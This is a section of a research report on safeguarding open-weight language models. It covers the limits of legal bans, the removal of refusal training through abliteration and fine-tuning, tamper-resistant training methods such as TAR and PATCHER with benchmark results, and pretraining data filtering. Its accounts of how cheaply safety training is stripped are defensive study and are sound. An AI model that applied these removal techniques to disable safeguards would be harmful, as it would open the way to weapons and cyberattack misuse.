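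The usual reply is that a ban would come too late and stop the wrong people. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Bad actors abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and customers. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers and requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with US safety rules.

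The speed of copying is a strong reason not to rely on removal orders. Other people were distributing WizardLM-2 within hours, probably faster than a government could investigate a model and order its removal. Copies can also circulate without a central host. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, which people download from one another's computers, and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. Legally requiring developers to report incidents could alert the authorities but would not remove these copies either.

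Removing a model from the large platforms is also difficult. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safety filters had been removed. A platform would probably take a government order more seriously than its own content policy, but it would still have to find copies that users had renamed, converted or fine-tuned.

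An imperfect ban could still be useful if the harm depends on how many people use the model. In the invented example, suppose an order takes effect after the first month and cuts use of the open copies by 80%, and harm falls in proportion. The expected loss drops from 12 units to 0.05 × 10 × (1 + 23 × 0.2) = 2.8. A reduction like this is plausible for a model that defames people in ordinary applications, since most of those applications belong to companies that would obey the order. It is much less plausible for a model that helps with biological weapons, because a handful of determined people could do most of the damage, and they would be among those who kept their copies. The expected loss could then stay close to 12.

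Orders to cloud companies would probably have more effect on very large models, though customers who rent bare machines could still escape notice.

The United States had not tried a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it was relying on restrictions on government purchasing, technical defences and support for American competitors. The US government did force a leading model out of use in June, but that model was hosted.

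## Safety training built into the weights

Filters, bans and recalls work only on the developer's own service, so a downloaded copy has only the safeguards that training put into its weights. The most common is refusal training, which Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia all give their open-weight models, according to the AI safety group Alice (2026). It stops many casual requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse it cheaply. Researchers have spent several years trying to make that harder.

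### What refusal training changes

A model learns about toxins and malware during pre-training, before refusal training starts. In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most likely reply to such requests. This does not penalise the model for having the knowledge, so it stays in the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that limit what a model can do, such as removing hazardous documents from its training data, from alignment safeguards that shape how it behaves, such as refusal training.

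Changing only the stated reason for a harmful request can be enough to make a model answer it. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The technical content of the requests was identical, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. In 15% of all answers, the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. The sample also included two models with their safety training deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

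Safety training is easy to remove partly because of how models represent refusal. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. Alice's report summarises findings that refusal corresponds to a single direction in the space of these states, roughly one pattern that is strong when the model is about to decline and weak when it isn't. Removing this pattern, which researchers and hobbyists call "abliteration", can therefore stop refusals without much damage to the model's other behaviour.

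Fine-tuning also removes refusals, without the attacker having to locate any pattern. The attacker trains the model on examples of compliance, using the same algorithm that taught it to refuse. This training can be very short because it only has to change the model's habit of refusing, not teach it any chemistry.

A company can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless customer records, because the new training changes the weights that produce the refusals and includes nothing to preserve that behavior.

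### What removal costs

Removing safety training was already cheap before 2025. The Combating Terrorism Center's article cites one experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed a commercial model's safety behaviour, and another in which less than $200 of computing cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight open model to about 1%. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's.

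The figure fell further in February 2026, when *GRP-Obliteration* (Salem, 2026) showed that a single prompt, with no example answer, was enough to undo the safety training of language models while largely preserving their usefulness. The experiments covered fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion weights, from families that included Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The stories about guardrails removed "in minutes" that spread in early summer 2026 seem to originate from a test by the Financial Times and Alice. The Irish Times reprinted the Financial Times article on 25 May as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about lethal doses of ricin that the original had refused. Google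 told the Financial Times that such removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models before launch. Meta declined to comment.

The tool's developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. Alice's report, published a month earlier, counted over 4,800 models tagged as abliterated on Hugging Face, with only 3.5 million downloads. The two counts cover different sets of models and are hard to reconcile, and the larger download figure comes from the developer, who has a reason to be proud of it. On either count, though, an altered model averages hundreds or thousands of downloads, so most people who use such models have let someone else remove the safety training.

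New models lose their safeguards quickly. The tool's creator claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on August 31 a Palo Alto startup launched a version of it without many of the usual safeguards, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). The startup advertises its models as AI that "doesn't say no".

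Safety training is harder to remove from larger models. The Combating Terrorism Center's article describes removal at the largest scale as uncertain and reports measurable performance losses in some models whose safety training was removed. It also reports that people have stripped safety training from large open-weight systems within days of release, and that targeted removal has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. When Moonshot published the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say how well its safety training would resist removal.

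### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model safer even after an attacker has modified it, whereas ordinary refusal training targets only the model as released. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly to prevent access to knowledge useful for weapons. They worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights.

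1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random values. This first safeguard does not have to survive an attack.
2. The developer simulates an attack on the current weights, drawn at random from a prepared set. Each simulated attack consists of 64 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed one batch of examples.
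3. The developer measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text. The more of the knowledge the attack has recovered, the larger the penalty.
4. The developer works out a change to the original weights that should reduce this penalty, and adds a second penalty for any loss of ordinary ability.
5. The developer makes the change, discards the attacked version and starts again from step 2. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times for each field of knowledge.

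In step 4, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, calculates the correction that would help the attacked version, and applies that correction to the original. This approximation avoids tracing the calculation back through the whole attack to find exactly how each original weight affects the result 64 steps later, which would take a great deal of computation.

As a formula, the training looks for the weights that solve

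min_θ  λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for all the model's weights, and min_θ for the search for the weights that make the whole expression as small as possible.
- attack(θ) stands for the weights an attacker has after fine-tuning θ.
- E is the average over attacks drawn from the prepared set.
- D_TR is a collection of hazardous text, and L_TR is the penalty from step 3, which is small when the attacked model handles that text badly.
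- D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain is the penalty for losing ordinary ability.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that set how much each penalty counts. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 for biology and computer security and 3 for chemistry, and λ₂ to 1.

The penalty for lost ability has two parts:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here x is a passage of ordinary text, and E is the average over such passages. L_LM is the usual next-token prediction error. h_θ(x) is the model's internal state as it processes the passage, and h₀(x) is the state that the model from step 1 had on the same passage. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the two states. The model therefore has to keep predicting ordinary text well, in much the same way as before.

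The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point. When L_TR instead rewarded high training error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error spike during the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered.

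They tested the result with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to, but not the same as, the knowledge needed for weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They attacked the biology version in 26 ways and the other two in 24, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for TAR and for LLMU, the earlier unlearning method that held up best on average. Ordinary ability is the score on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

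| Field | No defence | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Ordinary ability without defence | Ordinary ability with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After an average attack, the model with TAR still did little better than guessing in two of the three fields, while LLMU had lost nearly all its effect. TAR also reduced the model's ordinary ability by an average of 10.6 points. That is a large loss for a commercial developer, since users choose between models on much smaller differences.

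TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning, models with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5% of harmful requests, and models with TAR complied with about 62% or 64% (the paper gives both figures). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning methods that use less computation by training only a small set of added weights. They expected later work to fix this and concluded that progress was possible.

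### Repeating the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, tested TAR again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, together with RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions towards random noise. They started with the original code and published models, and mostly used the kinds of attack that each method was supposed to withstand.

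The simplest change they made was to run each attack five times, because the results of fine-tuning vary by chance, for example with the order in which the model processes the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that, of three of the attacks on TAR, two failed completely and the third raised the model's score on the biology questions to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of five attempts at each of these attacks exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. Against RepNoise, the best of five attempts also left the model about as harmful as one without the defence at two of the three training speeds tested.

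The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the original teams had measured correctly. But they had measured only one attempt, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can make as many as their budget allows.

Averages cause a similar problem. In an invented example, 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one brings it to 70%. The average is 26.6%, which looks like an almost perfect defence, but an attacker would use the one attack that works. Qi and colleagues point out that Tamirisa's team reported an average over 28 attacks on the biology model, 20 of which were variations on one approach with the same data.

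They also tested whether TAR and RepNoise remove knowledge. They argue that if a model has lost information, training it on material that lacks this information should not bring it back. But when they fine-tuned the TAR model on the text it was supposed to remember, which contained no hazardous biology, its score on the hazardous questions largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its readiness to answer harmful questions. Both methods had apparently blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. Refusal training has the same weakness, which the developers had set out to avoid.

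The safeguards in an early version of the TAR model failed even without an attack on its weights. The standard test looks only at which answer letter the model ranks first. When Qi and colleagues put the biology questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or another model read the full answers, the score rose from 25% to above 45%. A newer version of TAR no longer had this flaw but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

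They traced TAR's remaining protection to the first few steps of an attack, when the attacker's training became unstable and the resulting jumps in the weights probably damaged the model. Standard methods for stabilizing training were enough to get past this. Instability is a fragile basis for a safeguard, since people who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes routinely use the same methods.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the earlier version of their paper that Qi's team examined, but only hundreds of steps in the final version. Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. Researchers who introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences last several hundred steps when other teams test them, and that models with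 longer-lasting defences tend to lose a good deal of general knowledge and fluency.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues studied two defences closely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a standard test and applied it to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of them with added defences. They attacked each model in nine ways. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

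In this search, the most harmful version of a model counts only if it loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test. Without this rule, the search can produce models that agree to everything but know too little to be much use to a criminal. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the rule was not applied.

The StrongREJECT scale rates the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, based on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Under the worst attack, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by much less. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

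The defences did little against deliberate attacks. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% without TAR. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four ended within 0.04 of the undefended Llama and Qwen chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to 7–9%, while the average score after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or higher.

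Defences could be more effective against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and a dataset in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and tuned the defences for those conditions. A defence called Booster then cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of one Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such an attack resembles a business fine-tuning a model on data that contains a little unsuitable material, so a defence against it is worth having even if it does not stop anyone who means to remove the safeguards.

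The main test stops at models with 8 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger. In two early experiments on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Both scores were higher than those of the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. These results give no reason to expect that size protects a model, but two runs are weak evidence about a model with a trillion weights. The test also leaves out data filtering and covers only defences that make models refuse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) likewise found that simple attacks can defeat defences of this kind.

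### Training against longer attacks

The best recent case for progress is *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), by a team at Tsinghua University and three other institutions. It argues that earlier defences failed because they were trained against attacks that were too short. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained only against 64-step attacks to withstand an attack of 2,000 steps. Simulating long attacks takes a lot of computation, however, because TAR needs a fresh attack for every update of the model.

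Their method, PATCHER, uses each simulated attack many times. It first fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector. It then makes 1,000 updates to the original model with the aim of keeping it safe even when this attack vector is added to its weights. After that it simulates a new attack on the improved model, and repeats the cycle 15 times. The defender minimises

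L_def = α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the attack vector, and L for the model's error on a set of safe answers. The number α sets how much the attacked model counts compared with the model as it stands, and the team used 0.5. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that longer simulated attacks bring the defender's calculation closer to the right correction, and that reusing an attack vector for a while adds only a small error.

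PATCHER was tested mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The attacker fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that the model fulfilled afterwards.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
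| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| Second collection | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Third collection | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

The first row is a large improvement, and the model still learned the mathematics about as well as an undefended one. Training took roughly twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors. A commercial developer could afford this, because safety training is a small part of the cost of a large model. PATCHER also made the model harder to manipulate with cleverly worded prompts.

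The other rows show how much PATCHER depends on the defender guessing the attacker's data. Against the third collection, it reduced the success rate by less than five percentage points. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and simulating attacks of more than about 300 steps brought diminishing gains. In the main test, four-fifths of the attacker's data was harmless, but someone with a private copy of the model has no reason to include harmless data. The team reports that PATCHER also remained effective with other mixtures and on models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

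TAR did worse in this test than no special defence. That may reflect a real weakness, or the difficulty of setting up a rival team's method well. Hossain and colleagues found that retuning a defence could noticeably improve it against weak attacks. PATCHER's own figures call for similar caution because they come from its designers, and TAR also looked strong in the paper that introduced it. An outside team would need to run a search like the one in TamperBench, with repeated attempts, to show how much of PATCHER's improvement lasts.

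### What "resistant" can mean

No one has a method that makes removal impossible, so resistance is a matter of cost. A reasonable measure is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

R = min cost(a), over all attacks a for which harm(a) ≥ H and ability(a) ≥ 0.9 · ability₀

R is the model's resistance. For each attack a, harm(a) is the model's harmfulness after the attack, and H is the harmfulness at which the developer would consider the safeguard broken. The model's general ability is ability₀ before the attack and ability(a) after it. The factor of 0.9 is the limit Hossain and colleagues used, and a developer worried about a particular kind of misuse might choose another limit or measure ability only in the relevant field.

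Researchers usually state how much training an attack takes in steps, which is convenient but can mislead. One of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated had 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, so the model processed 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The main attack in the PATCHER paper had 2,000 steps of four examples each, or 8,000 examples. The first attack had half as many steps but processed eight times as many examples, and the models also differed in size. It would be more useful to report the steps, the number and kind of examples, the amount of computation, and the number of failed attempts before one succeeded.

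Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards currently costs little. Some models resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, mainly those whose developers filtered the training data. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks on these models may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing, but nobody has established how big.

The cost of training a comparable model without safeguards also limits how much resistance a defence in the weights can provide. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the original model's pre-training cost. Current defences are far below this upper limit. If pre-training took a million steps, 500 steps of fine-tuning would be 0.05% of them, and an even smaller share of the computing, since fine-tuning usually processes far fewer examples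 at each step.

In practice the limit is often lower, because an attacker can switch to an equally capable open-weight model that lacks this resistance, if one exists. As with marginal risk, the safeguard therefore matters most in a model clearly more capable than other open-weight models.

Attackers also have to pay to remove a safeguard only once. Suppose a new defence raises the price of removal from $50 to $5,000. A person acting alone might give up, but if one group pays and uploads the altered model, as Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team could, everyone else gets it for nothing. A developer therefore has to compare the cost of removal with the budget of the best-funded attacker willing to share the result, rather than with an average user's budget.

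### Evidence that would justify relying on it

A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model could reasonably give some weight to a resistant safeguard if there were several kinds of evidence for it. The developer would first need a precise claim about what the safeguard withstands. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe, but a buyer can use it to judge whether the safe is suitable for its contents. The equivalent for a model would state the kinds of modification, the amount of data and computing, and the loss of ability that the tests allowed.

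Tests of the claim would have to look for the worst result by searching over many settings for each attack, repeating each attempt, and reporting the most harmful model found at each level of cost. They should include fine-tuning on harmless data and questions in several formats, since both exposed hidden knowledge in models trained with TAR. The testers should have no stake in the defence and should know exactly how it works, as a real attacker would after reading the paper. Testing only with attacks designed before the defence existed gives little evidence of how it will hold up once people study it.

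The developer would also need results for the model it intends to publish. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns models of 8 billion weights or fewer, and extrapolating from it would be unreliable, as TAR's large loss of ability in one test and much smaller loss in another show. Finally, the developer would have to compare the measured cost of removal with what the people it is worried about can afford. A few thousand dollars may be a serious obstacle to a teenager experimenting with malware, but it is no obstacle to a state or a well-funded criminal group.

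No published method meets this standard. Qi and colleagues caution against relying too much on such methods "in their current state", and the Combating Terrorism Center's article says that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown a solution in public. The article recommends that developers test how well a model's safeguards resist removal before they publish it. Such a test can show how long a safeguard is likely to last. If that is only a few hours, the developer has to make the release decision as if the safeguard did not exist. It then needs to know what the model can do without its refusals, which OpenAI set out to measure for gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

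## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has dangerous knowledge to reveal. Filtering the training data keeps that knowledge out of the weights from the start, so every copy of the model lacks it and users have no component to switch off.

### How a filter works

A training collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and running a careful classifier over all of them would take a lot of compute. Developers therefore run a quick check on every document and look more closely only at the ones it flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

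1. **Keyword screen.** They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two, about 92% of the main collection, went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** A small text model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples. These included ordinary biology texts, so that it would learn to tell a textbook chapter from a paper on making a virus more infectious.
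3. **Removal.** Documents that scored above a chosen threshold were left out. To keep the share of scientific text roughly constant, the team filled the space with documents that the keyword screen had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

A low threshold removes a lot of harmless biology, while a high one lets hazardous documents through. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again.

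### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Unlike refusal, which is a single behavior, knowledge consists of many separate facts. Fine-tuning a model on a description of one virus teaches it little about another, so an attacker needs a collection of suitable documents to supply the missing knowledge.

This reasoning applies better to detailed knowledge than to general behaviour. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a crime, whereas a laboratory technique appears in only a small part of the training data. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their review, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gave more durable protection than filtering out narrow topics. They also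 report that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the keyword screen caught, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the text for a shorter final phase. For a third, they used the same filter in the main phase, but in the final phase they kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, so they removed only 5% there.

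The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark that Tamirisa's team had used for TAR. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, so the team made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions for which the model was never shown the options together, and the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

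On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. Circuit breaking is a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text.

The team found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. This is encouraging, but the models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the team had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP questions. Standard tests might also miss some effects of removing a twelfth of the documents.

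Filtering did best against fine-tuning. The attackers trained each model on the hazardous collection for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might do by accident, did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. An attack that manipulates the model's internal states directly worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the others. The team suspects that it had improved the models' guessing.

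They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, and mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This added no convincing protection, and it often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters because many people now use models as agents that search the web and read what they find.

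Circuit breaking helped here, since models with that defence often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against several other attacks. But when the attackers first fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract, all of the defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may be of little help to a person who can find the right paper. This is a fair point about looking up facts, which is all the test measured. But a capable model could also explain a difficult paper to a novice, combine several papers or work out why an experiment had failed, and filtering may do less to prevent that kind of help.

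### Comparison with other safeguards

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, and described the comparison as its safeguards researchers' best guesses. It named data curation, which includes filtering, as one of the two most important techniques. The other was auditing with full access to the weights, which measures risk but does not reduce it.

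| Technique | The institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Data curation | Over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, but difficult to carry out on web-scale data |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Filters published with the model | Users can trivially disable them |
| Watermarks in the weights and other ways to trace models | People can get around them with some effort, but they remain useful to investigators |
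| Audits with full access | The best way to estimate the worst-case harm before a release |
| Keeping the weights private | A strong defence against many of the risks |

The "ten times" figure in the first row comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which institute staff helped to write, so the ranking is not independent support for that study. The institute said future research could change its judgement, and the relevant results from 2026 are mixed.

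### Filtering at larger scale

The most encouraging result comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a harmless article contains two dangerous sentences, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford either let the model read the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

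They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring fields such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To express how much a filter had set a model back, they asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error

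For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical examinations, without noticeable losses in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, so a developer can probably combine filtering with refusal training.

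Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making the model actively worse at the unwanted subject during pre-training. Their method alternates ordinary training steps, which reduce the prediction error, with gradient ascent, which increases it for the unwanted text:

- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; filtered text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + γ · ∇L(θ; unwanted text)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the prediction error, and ∇L for the direction in which changing the weights increases the error fastest. The numbers η and γ set the size of each step. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a model of one billion weights up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

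These models are much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and medicine is a much broader subject than how to make a particular weapon. Casper and colleagues were unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that filtering works better on larger models, but it is a guess that the trend would continue to models a thousand times larger.

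### Attackers who have the data

The main 2026 evidence against filtering concerns specialised models of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model is trained on text. Developers of such models often publish the weights and already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data.

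Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion weights. One of their tests scored how well the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 for no agreement to 1. Between the smallest and largest models, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore became more effective as the models grew, as it had in language models, and did little damage to performance on other proteins.

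Most of the effect, however, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance more there.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model. An attacker who wants viral proteins can easily find the data, since the sequences are in public scientific databases.

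Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about $50 per run, treating 10,000 training steps as enough to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect data to be the harder part. The WMDP collections and questions, which are deliberately less dangerous than real weapons material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

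How much protection filtering gives therefore depends on how scarce the missing material is. If a twentyfold gain like that in *DETER* carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* model, the computing cost would rise from $50 to about $1,000, still an affordable amount. The attacker would also need about 6 billion tokens of hazardous text, some 40 times what the WMDP biology collection contains, and repeating the same documents might not make up the difference. These are only rough estimates because the two experiments differ in subject and model size. As with refusals, one well-equipped group could do the work and publish the result.

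### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, while keeping general coding. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how the model gained hacking skills that the company had not set out to teach. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily with further training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks with checkable results.

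The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

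| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. With it, the model gained 47.7, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The most likely reason is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, try something, study the error and try again. It practises all of this on ordinary coding tasks, and filtering those out would ruin the product.

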